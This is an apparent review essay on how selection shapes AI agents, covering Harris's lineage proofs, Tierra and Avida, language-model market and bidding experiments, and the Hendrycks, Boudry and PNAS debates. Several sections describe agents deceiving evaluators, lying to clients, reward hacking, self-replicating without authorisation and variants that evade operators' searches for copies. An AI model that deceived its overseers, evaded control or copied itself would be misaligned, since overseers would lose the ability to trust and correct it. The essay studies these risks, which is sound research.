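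A program's descendants can't have a higher lineage exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes everything they will produce. The exponent can fall when a program designs a successor with worse prospects. In one of Harris's examples, a program with a fitness of 1 is equally likely to design a successor with a fitness of 0.5 or 1.5. Each later change is half the size of the one before, so descendants of the worse successor never reach 1, while those of the better one can approach 2. In other trees like this, the worse successor's lineage may gain share for a while, but its share eventually tends to zero. Harris describes evolution as winnowing out every branch whose exponent falls below that of the original program, provided all these exponents exist.

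When agents design their own successors, the survival of a valued trait depends more on what they design than on whether they have the trait themselves. A playful program that designs efficient, joyless successors could found the winning lineage, but its playfulness would not survive in that lineage.

Selection also requires variation among agents. Harris imagines a tree with a single path, in which each program designs exactly one possible successor. Fitness could start at 1 and halve with each generation, approaching zero. Agents within a generation are all the same, so selection has no effect, and the transmission term of the Price equation accounts for the whole change. Harris admits that this seems counterintuitive, since an AI would have little reason to design less capable successors, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

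### Keeping copies of earlier designs

One safeguard is to keep the old version. Harris calls a copy "locked" if it only produces copies of itself with the same fitness. His locking condition requires every program to have at least a fixed probability, η, of producing a locked copy. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness tends to the highest reachable value, f*, and eventually almost all running programs have a fitness close to f*.

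The proof compares locked copies of very fit programs with everything else. Suppose f* is 2, η is 0.1, and the threshold is 1.9, slightly below the maximum. By the definition of f*, the tree contains a program with a fitness above 1.9, and its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 per generation. At least a tenth of the offspring of unlocked programs above the threshold also join this locked group, so those programs contribute to the rest of the population by a factor of at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Programs below the threshold multiply by at most 1.9. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for any threshold closer to 2.

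The guarantee is much weaker if every program merely has a probability of at least η of designing some successor that is no less fit than itself. Long-run geometric mean fitness is then at least η × f*, which is only 0.2 with the same numbers, and average fitness may rise and fall forever.

The locking result does not establish how long convergence takes, and a design counts as "reachable" if it has any probability above zero. Suppose the best design requires ten successive steps, each with a probability of 1%. Its initial share would be about one in 10²⁰, and with a 1% advantage it would take about 4,600 generations to reach half the population. Harris's equations allow a share that small, but a real population of a billion agents would probably never produce the design at all.

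Locking also preserves fit designs whether or not they have traits people value. A eudaemonic program could leave perfect locked copies of itself and still lose nearly all of its population share to a fitter design. Since locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population, the share of agents still designing anything new would shrink toward zero. The result would be close to the static society Bostrom wanted to avoid, although competition would produce it without a ban on experiments.

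If fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't eliminate failures. Harris describes a series of programs whose fitness rises so quickly that each one outweighs everything before it. For example, 10% of each program's offspring might be locked copies and 1% the next improvement, while the remaining 89% have a fitness of zero. Average fitness grows without limit, but almost nine tenths of each new generation are failures.

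Expected usefulness converges to its value at fitness f* when fitness is bounded, locking holds, and the average usefulness of programs changes smoothly with fitness and has a lower limit. But if one program with a fitness of zero could cause a catastrophe, the harm from a tiny share of such programs might outweigh the benefits of all the rest. Harris concludes that keeping reproductive fitness bounded may help but doesn't by itself make evolution safe.

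### Selection for deception

Humans may also reward the wrong trait. Harris divides a program's fitness into a contribution from its real capability and one from its success in deceiving evaluators:

f = f_C + f_D

In his model, programs inherit capability and deception independently, so the fittest reachable program has the highest possible value of both. If locking holds and fitness is bounded, average fitness approaches that program's fitness, which requires both traits to approach their maximum values.

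Suppose capability can contribute at most 1 to fitness and deception at most 0.2. A fully capable honest program has a fitness of 1, while an equally capable deceptive one has 1.2. If the two types begin with equal shares, the honest type falls to about 1% of the population after 25 generations. Making honest programs more capable doesn't help in the long run, because deceptive programs can reach the same capability.

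The result depends on deception and capability contributing independently to fitness. If the effort of deceiving evaluators reduced a program's capability contribution from 1 to 0.7, the deceptive program would have a fitness of 0.9 and the honest one would win. The same would happen if evaluators caught and penalized deception often enough to make its average contribution negative. Harris's proof therefore doesn't show that competition always produces deception.

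As a remedy, he suggests allocating resources by automated, objective tests. A program that can't gain resources by impressing a person gains nothing by deceiving one. It might still exploit flaws in the test, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The remedy could also weaken other valued conduct. In Brennan and colleagues' model, an automated scorer that rewards only finished tasks gradually reverses what agents have learned about following rules.

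### Agents that respond to one another

The programs on Harris's tree don't communicate, and they don't change how they design successors after observing other programs or humans. Humans respond to the programs only by applying the same rule for allocating resources. In practice, evaluators who discovered a deception could change their tests, and deceptive agents could look for ways around the new ones. Honest agents might help evaluators by exposing deceptive rivals if this gained them resources.

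Agents that understood the risks of redesign might also avoid it. A commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that if it is hard to give an AI the right goals, the first superhuman AI will have the same difficulty with its successors. If it cares about its present goals, it may refuse to build an improved version that might not share them. Such caution would slow value change within its lineage, but a lineage that took the risk could gain a larger share of the population unless something stopped it.

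The tree also rules out merging code from different lineages or reusing parts of earlier systems, both of which are routine in software development. If one lineage was honest and another was more capable, a designer could merge the two, and honesty would not have to disappear with the less capable lineage.

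## Experiments with evolving software and language-model agents

Harris's self-designing programs exist only in proofs, but researchers have evolved real programs for decades. Recent experiments use language-model agents, which can lie, cooperate or cut corners in ways the earlier programs could not. Some of these experiments select among agents, while others train a single model or ask an agent to revise its own instructions.

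### Tierra and Avida

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a system in which short programs copied themselves inside a computer's memory. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (Taylor, 2014) reports that Ray wrote one program by hand and placed it in an empty block of memory. The program copied itself one instruction at a time, and its copies did the same until the memory was full. The operating system then deleted older programs to make room. Random copying errors introduced variation. A program's fitness was the rate at which it left copies, since nobody scored the programs.

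The programs evolved to copy themselves faster, and some became parasites. Ray's programming language let a program find and run code belonging to a neighbour. A short program could therefore use the copying routine of a longer "host" instead of carrying its own. It had less to copy, but it couldn't reproduce without a host. Hosts then evolved resistance, and "hyperparasites" appeared that exploited the parasites. Ray hadn't designed any of these types, although they depended on his decision to let programs run each other's code. Eventually, the only new variants in each run were ones with no effect on fitness.

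Charles Ofria, Titus Brown and Christoph Adami began developing a related system, Avida, in 1993. Its programs also copy themselves, but they can reproduce faster by solving problems that the experimenter has chosen. The survival-of-the-flattest experiment used Avida. In another study, experimenters rewarded nine increasingly difficult tasks, and complex abilities evolved. Taylor points out that the experimenters had built the pressure towards complexity into those rewards.

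Both systems started with a program that could already copy itself, whereas Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with random 32-byte programs in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. The programs mutated and interacted in pairs, and self-copying arose without anyone writing it in. The ability to solve mathematical problems evolved alongside self-copying, and the demands of the problems affected how the programs copied themselves.

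### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated a market with twenty agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which began as reworded versions of the same two sentences describing an assistant for an arithmetic service. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

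Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent's balance fell below zero, the experimenters replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Fitness in this setup is the rate at which an agent's prompt gets copied.

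The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and at the initial accuracy of 37% it lost an average of 215 units a round. An agent in the token market broke even at 100 tokens, and at the initial average of 309 tokens it lost 209 units a round. At these rates, an agent in either market would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

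The experimenters ran each market ten times, along with ten runs of the neutral condition, in which they removed and copied agents at random.

| Average over ten runs | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
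| Largest lineage's share at the end | 47% | 93% | 32% |

Each market increased the trait it rewarded, but the token market also sharply reduced accuracy, which it neither rewarded nor penalized. This was a correlated response, like the loss of play in a population selected for working speed. Agents that wrote out their steps used more tokens and made fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so selection hadn't created it.

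The surviving prompts are easy to interpret because they are in English. In the accuracy market, they contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations". In the token market, one described the agent as "a silent calculator" and another included the sentence "Silence is mandatory".

In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs. Token and neutral runs both replaced about two agents per round, so the difference came from which agents died and which were copied. The accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents per round. An agent in that market that was right more than 80% of the time usually made a profit and stayed solvent. It could have kept a habit that slightly reduced its accuracy, but it would have been copied only if it was among the five most profitable. In the token market, most agents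 ran at a loss, and even a small saving in tokens could delay bankruptcy. These conditions are closer to the near-subsistence economy Hanson expects for uploads.

### What the neutral condition rules out

The neutral condition helps separate selection from bias in the rewording. If the model that reworded the prompts tended to add phrases such as "work carefully", accuracy could rise even if accurate agents left no more copies than others. This effect is part of the transmission term of the Price equation. The neutral condition estimates that term because random removal and copying make the expected covariance zero.

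The 29-point rise in accuracy in the neutral condition had a p-value of 0.039, or 0.117 after the experimenters corrected for running twelve tests. If a bias in the rewording caused that rise, it might also explain up to about half of the 57-point rise in the accuracy market. It probably explains less, because that market replaced only about 19 agents per run, compared with 50 in the neutral condition, so the rewording had less opportunity to affect accuracy.

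Final accuracy in each market differed significantly from the neutral result, as did token use in the token market. The increase in token use in the accuracy market was not significantly different from the neutral result, so the experimenters don't attribute it to selection. The evidence is strongest for the collapse in accuracy, because any bias in rewording seems to have favored higher accuracy.

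The design also rules out the possibility that agents wrote less as a strategy to save money. They had no information about how the market paid them or that they could go bankrupt, received no feedback, and had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that reworded the prompts had no information about the market either. Prompts that happened to produce short answers survived and were copied more often.

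Other simulations give individual agents more reason to adapt. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents use energy to write tokens, at a rate that depends on model size, and shut down when they run out. They can regain energy by completing jobs or receiving donations. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents have access to their remaining energy and lifetime, and in one recorded exchange an agent repeatedly stole energy from another. If such agents became more frugal or aggressive, the experimenters would have to determine whether survivors had different inherited traits or whether individuals had responded to the danger.

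Pilgrim and colleagues call their design deliberately minimal. They used one model and one kind of task, and adjusted the population size, the number of rounds and the rewording instruction in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or talk with each other. Real customers who checked the answers would probably abandon an arithmetic service that was wrong nine times in ten, so the token market is a better model of work that buyers can't or don't verify.

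### Cooperation across generations

Selection doesn't always favour traits that people dislike. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied generosity in groups of twelve agents. In each round, one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. Everyone could become richer if everyone gave, but each agent would do better by keeping its own resources and receiving from others. No pair met again, so an agent could benefit from being generous only through its reputation. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been when it was last a donor, and how its partner in that round had behaved before that, going back up to three rounds.

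After twelve rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote their own modified strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and there were five runs for each of three models. Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably improve with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o.

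Even with Claude, only three of the five runs became cooperative. First-generation donations averaged 50% to 54% of resources in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may depend on a threshold of initial generosity, which would be a critical mass like the one in the coordination game. But with only five runs, there is a one-in-ten chance that the two uncooperative runs would have the lowest initial donations even if initial generosity had no effect.

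A second version allowed donors to spend resources on punishing the recipient. This option to enforce a norm helped the Claude groups, which punished in only 0.06% of encounters, but made the Gemini groups poorer because they punished in about 14%.

This experiment combines selection between agents with deliberate strategy and social learning. The agents knew that the best-performing half would survive, and newcomers could reason about how to improve on the survivors' advice. In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were more generous than the agents that were eliminated, compared with two generations of the most successful GPT-4o run. Newcomers in the Claude run were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while newcomers in the GPT-4o run were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that this bias among newcomers might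 explain the difference between the models. A control that kept six agents at random in each generation would have helped to separate the effect of the bias from that of selection.

Every agent in a run used the same model, so the experiment also can't show whether a cooperative model would outcompete a selfish one. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that could. In it, 512 simulated users each choose an AI model and an attitude for it to adopt. Users tend to copy choices that earned more, and each choice also has a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. That is about 2.6 random changes per generation across the population, enough to stop any combination from taking over permanently. Selection acts on users' choices of agent, so the agents themselves don't have to reproduce.

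Cooperation did well in two other studies. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts language models' strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma through a Moran process and finds a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), agents with different moral dispositions live in a simulated society of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Selfish agents did badly across 20 runs, while those who helped everyone, or helped those who helped them, had the most stable outcomes. The experimenters assigned these dispositions and built a world in which mutual help was important for survival. The results therefore support the claim that concern for others can be an advantage in such a world, but they don't show how often real markets would resemble it.

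### Training for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition that acts through training. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would say about both messages.

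In this experiment, the audience selects among messages, and training changes the model that wrote them. No agent dies or leaves copies. A company might get a similar result by keeping whichever of many models sold best, but El and Zou didn't test that.

Training usually made the messages more popular. Llama trained with text feedback beat its untrained version in about 56% of sales contests. Human judges also preferred the trained version's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. The table shows how often an automated checker flagged messages as harmful before and after training with text feedback.

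| Messages flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

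Nine of the ten rates rose, but some large percentage increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 40% increase in misrepresentation amounts to about four more pitches in every 1,024. Its disinformation on social media nearly tripled, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter.

In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. One version had a 6.3-point gain in win rate and a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. The other had a 5.9-point gain in win rate and the 14% rise.

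The results also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still increased by an average of 18% and 19%. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%.

It is also unclear how much of the harm came from competition. Qwen's win rate in sales rose by only about half a percentage point with text feedback, yet its misrepresentation increased. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones. A neutral condition, in which another model was trained on messages chosen at random, would have shown whether further training on a model's own writing is enough to make it less accurate.

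### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues studied agents that competed for contracts. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other can finish in 10 days but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise everything the client wants. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the facts and counts the falsehoods.

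After a session, the bidder learned whether it had won, reflected on its performance and rewrote its own instructions. This is self-revision, with no selection between agents. Each agent did this only once, because Ying and colleagues wanted to isolate the immediate effect.

Even without explicit permission to deceive, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions before revising their instructions, and in 90% to 98% afterward. The average number of falsehoods per session also rose for every model, including GPT-5, which went from 3.46 to 3.92. The experiment therefore shows existing deception becoming somewhat more common rather than honest agents starting to deceive.

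Win rates rose much more, from between 2% and 10% to between 20% and 48%, but these figures are hard to interpret. The "before" figures are identical to those for bidders who made a single proposal without any dialogue. In that format, bidders in either position won no more than 12% of the time, although the client was told to choose one of the two bidders, so win rates should average about 50%.

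Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In evolutionary game theory, this means that once a whole population uses the strategy, a rare alternative can't spread. One agent's revision of its own prompt can't establish this, because the test requires a population of mostly deceptive agents and a few honest ones, in which more successful agents leave more copies.

The "neutral" version of the experiment gave agents no advice about honesty, but it told them whether they had won and asked how they could do better, so it was not a neutral control in Pilgrim and colleagues' sense. Another version advised agents to protect their reputation and not lie, but agents in this part of the study also had explicit permission to misrepresent themselves, which conflicted with the advice. One model that followed the advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro, won every contest in a sample of ten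 scenarios. It told falsehoods in fewer of its turns than under the neutral version but made more false claims in total, so its success is weak evidence of how an honest bidder would have done.

A dishonest bidder in this arena never has to deliver the website. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may not capture long-term reputation, which made generosity advantageous in Vallinder and Hughes's game. If clients could review completed work and share their opinions, a bidder that missed its deadline might lose more future contracts than it had gained by lying.

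### Experiments that remove selection

Some newer studies examine the processes that a neutral condition is meant to measure. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) studies drift in groups of 2 to 32 agents that choose among arbitrary names with no external reward. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) has a language model repeatedly rewrite computer programs without selection, to find out where the rewriting alone leads. A bias in the model's rewriting could reduce the variety of programs even if no program had an advantage. In an evolving population, this loss of variety could leave selection with less to act on, or be mistaken for a takeover by the fittest type.

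*Habitats* (2026) comes closer to evolving goals because it evolves reward functions, the rules that determine what a learning agent tries to achieve. Its controls keep the same rule for choosing survivors but change how a language model produces new reward functions. They can therefore test whether planned variation works better than simpler rewriting, but they can't show how much of the change selection caused. The results come from only three runs per method.

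The most informative experiment on honesty or play would combine Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral condition with a test of the valued trait. To test honesty, experimenters could let agents cheat, reward them only for finished work, and compare them with a population in which survival was random. They could then start rewarding honest work and measure how quickly honesty returned.

### From prompts to lasting values

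Pilgrim and colleagues give the clearest evidence that selection can change how language-model agents behave, but their agents inherited only a short set of instructions. The underlying model stayed the same, and an operator could restore the original behaviour by restoring the original prompt. Behaviour can change in this way without a change in what an agent values. An agent instructed to "respond as quickly as possible" gives worse answers whether or not it cares about accuracy. To show that values had changed, researchers would have to find similar behaviour in new tasks, under different instructions and after the original reward had ended.

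Even values written into a prompt may disappear before selection can act on them. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave agents opposing positions on a contested policy. In the five models they tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. When agents discussed the issue, GPT-4.1 agents still formed separate camps, but agents using GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5 abandoned theirs. A lineage of copies might therefore keep a prompted value in isolation but lose it in conversation with others.

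Extending these results to uploads is a larger step. Nobody can run such an experiment on uploads yet, and an upload's character would be spread through a simulated brain instead of written in a paragraph of text. Its copies could also be exact, whereas the experimenters reworded every new agent's prompt. The token market shows that competition can unintentionally eliminate a useful trait because the trait is tied to a disadvantage. Whether play, friendship or consciousness is tied to a disadvantage in the same way depends on how minds work, which experiments with arithmetic prompts can't reveal.

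The main language-model experiments also didn't require agents to reproduce on their own. Pilgrim and colleagues kept the population at twenty and gave each new agent 1,000 units. The average agent still lost 60 units in the final round of the token market, so the population depended on units supplied by the experimenters. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents did gather energy and use it to reproduce in a simulated world. Most reproduced soon after reaching the minimum of 150 units, while others built up larger reserves first. All the agents began with identical prompts, so this variation doesn't show that an inherited preference for early or late reproduction spread. Tierra's programs did copy themselves and pass on their differences, but they had no values that selection could remove, and they eventually stopped producing anything new.

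## Natural selection or domestication of engineered agents

Researchers disagree about whether natural selection or domestication is the better guide to the AI agents that companies build, copy and discard. Both processes meet Lewontin's conditions. Selection made the agents in the token market worse at arithmetic, which nobody wanted, whereas dog breeders have used selection to make animals gentler. The dispute mixes three questions: whether selection acts on AI agents at all, who or what determines which of them multiply, and whether the traits that spread are bad for people. Fitness here means the rate at which a design spreads, whether by copying, sale or imitation.

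### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that the most influential future AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

He argues that AI agents will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. He expects many different agents instead of one, because armies, firms and individuals need different things. New agents will resemble earlier ones even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse successful architectures, data and training environments. Some designs will also spread faster than others, as web browsers did. Users abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as Chrome.

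These conditions are easy to meet, so meeting them doesn't show that selection will override what developers intend. Hendrycks's argument that it will relies on competition. Suppose an agent has produced good advertisements for a year from detailed instructions. Its owners may find it more efficient to ask for a new campaign and leave the details to the agent, and later to give it a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Firms that refuse lose business to competitors that delegate more. Eventually AI agents develop the next generation of agents, and the original designers' intentions have less and less influence.

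As evidence that competition already erodes safety, he compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Programmers could inspect Deep Blue's rules. AlphaZero could easily have beaten Deep Blue and can learn other games, but its decisions are harder to explain. The comparison supports the claim that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it doesn't show that the newer program is more selfish.

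Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. For example, male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers then mate again sooner, so a gene for kindness to all cubs would not last long.

He expects AI agents with weak constraints to outcompete those with strong ones. An agent instructed not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one instructed never to break it. Suppose a job offers an extra $500 for breaking a rule, with a 10% chance of a $2,000 fine. The less constrained agent gains an average of $300 by breaking the rule. If the fine rises to $6,000, breaking the rule loses $100 on average, so a well-informed agent obeys and earns as much as its law-abiding rival. Fines can therefore remove the advantage of weak constraints. Weak constraints become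 a disadvantage only if the agent misjudges the risk, or if customers can detect its attitude to the law and refuse to buy it.

Hendrycks makes a similar argument about self-preservation. If one agent is easy to switch off and another is so integrated into a company's operations that switching it off would be expensive, the company is more likely to keep the second, even when neither agent cares whether it continues to exist.

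*Selfish* is a very broad term in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's article, applies it to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. One of its examples is an AI that helps people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs, which an obedient tool could do because its owner asked it to. The broad definition makes it easier to show that selfish AIs will spread, but harder to infer that they will resist their owners or seek power for themselves.

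Hendrycks accepts that evolution sometimes produces cooperation, as in ants, but doubts that it would make AIs cooperate with people. Even in lineages as cooperative as Shulman's superorganisms, copies that sacrificed themselves for one another could be ruthless towards everyone else.

### Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that these conditions cover very different kinds of evolution, only some of which tend to produce selfish creatures.

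To compare them, they use Darwinian spaces, an idea from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith. Each dimension is a feature that a population can have to a greater or lesser degree. In paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, parents pass on their traits with high but imperfect fidelity, most variations are small, and success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck. Other populations are marginal cases, such as most computer viruses, which reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation.

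AI agents differ from the paradigm case of natural selection because engineers can copy them almost perfectly or redesign them in one step. They also acquire features from outside their own lineage, because companies borrow one another's ideas and some release their models openly. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix in this way.

That doesn't necessarily protect the traits people value. If one company finds that flattery keeps customers subscribed, its rivals can add flattery to their own agents within weeks, so the trait can spread without the first company's agents displacing the others. In the Price equation, imitation moves much of the change from the selection term to the transmission term, and may speed up the change.

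Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference. People can direct variation, by designing changes they expect to work, and selection, by deciding which designs to keep. Boudry and Friederich think directing selection matters more, because people who choose well among variants can get the result they want even if the variation is random.

### What domestication can and cannot promise

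Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed aggressive ones or prevented them from breeding. Such breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it favours the opposite of selfishness. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks begins with a definition of natural selection that includes dog breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

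Hendrycks and Godfrey-Smith both treat the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically minor. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether selection occurs. But it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread. For example, a wolf that threatens people may do well in a forest, while a dog that does so may be put down.

They regard current AI systems as domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build, test and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and leaving altered copies of itself. Even when developers use evolutionary algorithms, they decide when to start the process, what to reward and which results to use.

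Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, however. Breeders have also selected dogs for aggression, and an army could do the same with AI weapons. The comparison refutes the claim that selection must favour selfishness, but it doesn't show which traits AI developers will select for or whether they can recognise those traits.

### Markets that reward appearances

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders aim at a particular result, from unconscious selection, in which they favour some animals over others and change the breed without planning to. A market for AI agents could resemble unconscious selection, because each customer picks an agent and nobody decides what the population should become.

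Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can also make technology safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and serious security failures can ruin them. The 1988 bombing of a flight over Lockerbie contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting its accidents. Boudry and Friederich attribute such improvements to regulation, liability laws and customers who want safety. They acknowledge that AI has more uses than a reactor and more ways to fail.

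Their examples work best where customers or regulators can observe the harm. Plane crashes are widely reported, but a customer may never discover that an AI agent gave a wrong answer. The clients in Ying and colleagues' bidding arena and the audiences in El and Zou's experiments also could not check the claims they were choosing between.

A small example shows why a market might need checking. Suppose an honest agent gives the right answer 95% of the time, and its mistakes are always obvious. A flattering agent is right 80% of the time, and another 18% of its answers are wrong but look right. Each agent's copies multiply in proportion to the share of answers that customers accept. If nobody checks, customers accept 98% of the flattering agent's answers and 95% of the honest one's. The flattering agent's copies then grow from 1% of the population to half in about 150 rounds.

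If customers check a fraction c of the answers that look right, they accept 0.98 − 0.18c of the flattering agent's answers. The two agents do equally well when c is one sixth, and selection favours the honest agent when c is higher. Domestication can therefore work in a market where customers check only some answers, but it fails when checking costs customers more than the mistakes they would catch.

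None of this requires the flattering agent to want to survive or gain power. The table separates selfishness from the other two questions.

| Case | Does selection act? | What decides which variants multiply? | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeding dogs for meekness | Yes | Breeders' choices | Mostly good |
| Breeding dogs for fighting | Yes | Breeders' choices | Sometimes dangerous |
| The token market | Yes | A payment rule | Mostly wrong answers |
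| Tierra | Yes | Competition for memory | Harmless while confined |
| A single AI that deceives its testers | No | Nothing, as there is no population | Possibly catastrophic |

Selection among agents is therefore not evidence that they are dangerous, and an AI could be dangerous without it.

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, PNAS published a warning about "evolvable AI" by evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* lists self-deploying agents and evolutionary searches for better prompts among the developments pushing AI towards open-ended evolution. Pilgrim and colleagues cite Ramsey and Tao (2026) among others who have warned of uncontrolled AI evolution, and describe such arguments as largely abstract.

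Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder scenario", in which people control reproduction and set the selection criteria, from an "ecosystem scenario", in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these with domestication and going feral. He accepts the distinction but disagrees with them about how easily AI could pass from one to the other.

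One reason to expect a transition is that AI developers select for different traits than animal breeders do. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that breeders have mostly selected for traits that don't help animals escape human control, such as better wool in sheep. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could make systems better at deceiving people and escaping.

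Attempts to control reproduction could also favour agents that evade control, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose an operator repeatedly searches for unauthorised copies of an agent, and each search deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only half of those belonging to an evasive variant. Each search then multiplies the ratio of evasive to ordinary copies by 500. A variant that starts as one copy in 10,000 makes up about 5% of the survivors after one search and 96% after two. This calculation assumes that the variant already exists and that its copies inherit the ability to evade. Thorough searches make such a variant less likely to arise, because they leave fewer copies in which it could appear.

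A self-replicating program doesn't need to be intelligent to be dangerous. The rabies virus manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and the researchers argue that an efficient self-replicating program would eventually divert resources people need.

Boudry replied in a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but thought the researchers had overstated how close it was. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because testers of complex systems can only observe behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures.

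If an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. A million copies doing one task a day would then produce about ten such failures a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, his answer to the reply, Boudry points out that breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison shows that people can breed useful animals without understanding them, but it offers less reassurance about rare failures in software, because a defect missed in one agent, unlike a defect missed in one puppy, can be copied a million times within a day.

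Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They acknowledge that this behaviour did not evolve. Self-copying would provide reproduction, but evolution also requires copies that differ in heritable ways and survive long enough to compete.

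Müller and colleagues argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policy should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precaution can also kill people, and cites opposition to nuclear power and the suspension of a COVID vaccine. He still supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents into the wild. Such a ban would preserve most of the benefits of ordinary AI, so his objection applies more to broad limits on AI development.

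He also finds some reassurance in biology, where parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and viruses often become less lethal. These patterns are weak grounds for optimism about AI because a parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, whereas feral agents would need people only as long as people kept the computers running.

### Whether an agent needs something to gain

Boudry thinks the deeper mistake is to attribute an evolved creature's goals to software. A moth whose wings mimic something else doesn't know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception helps its genes spread. He argues that a deployed language model is different because its propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives.

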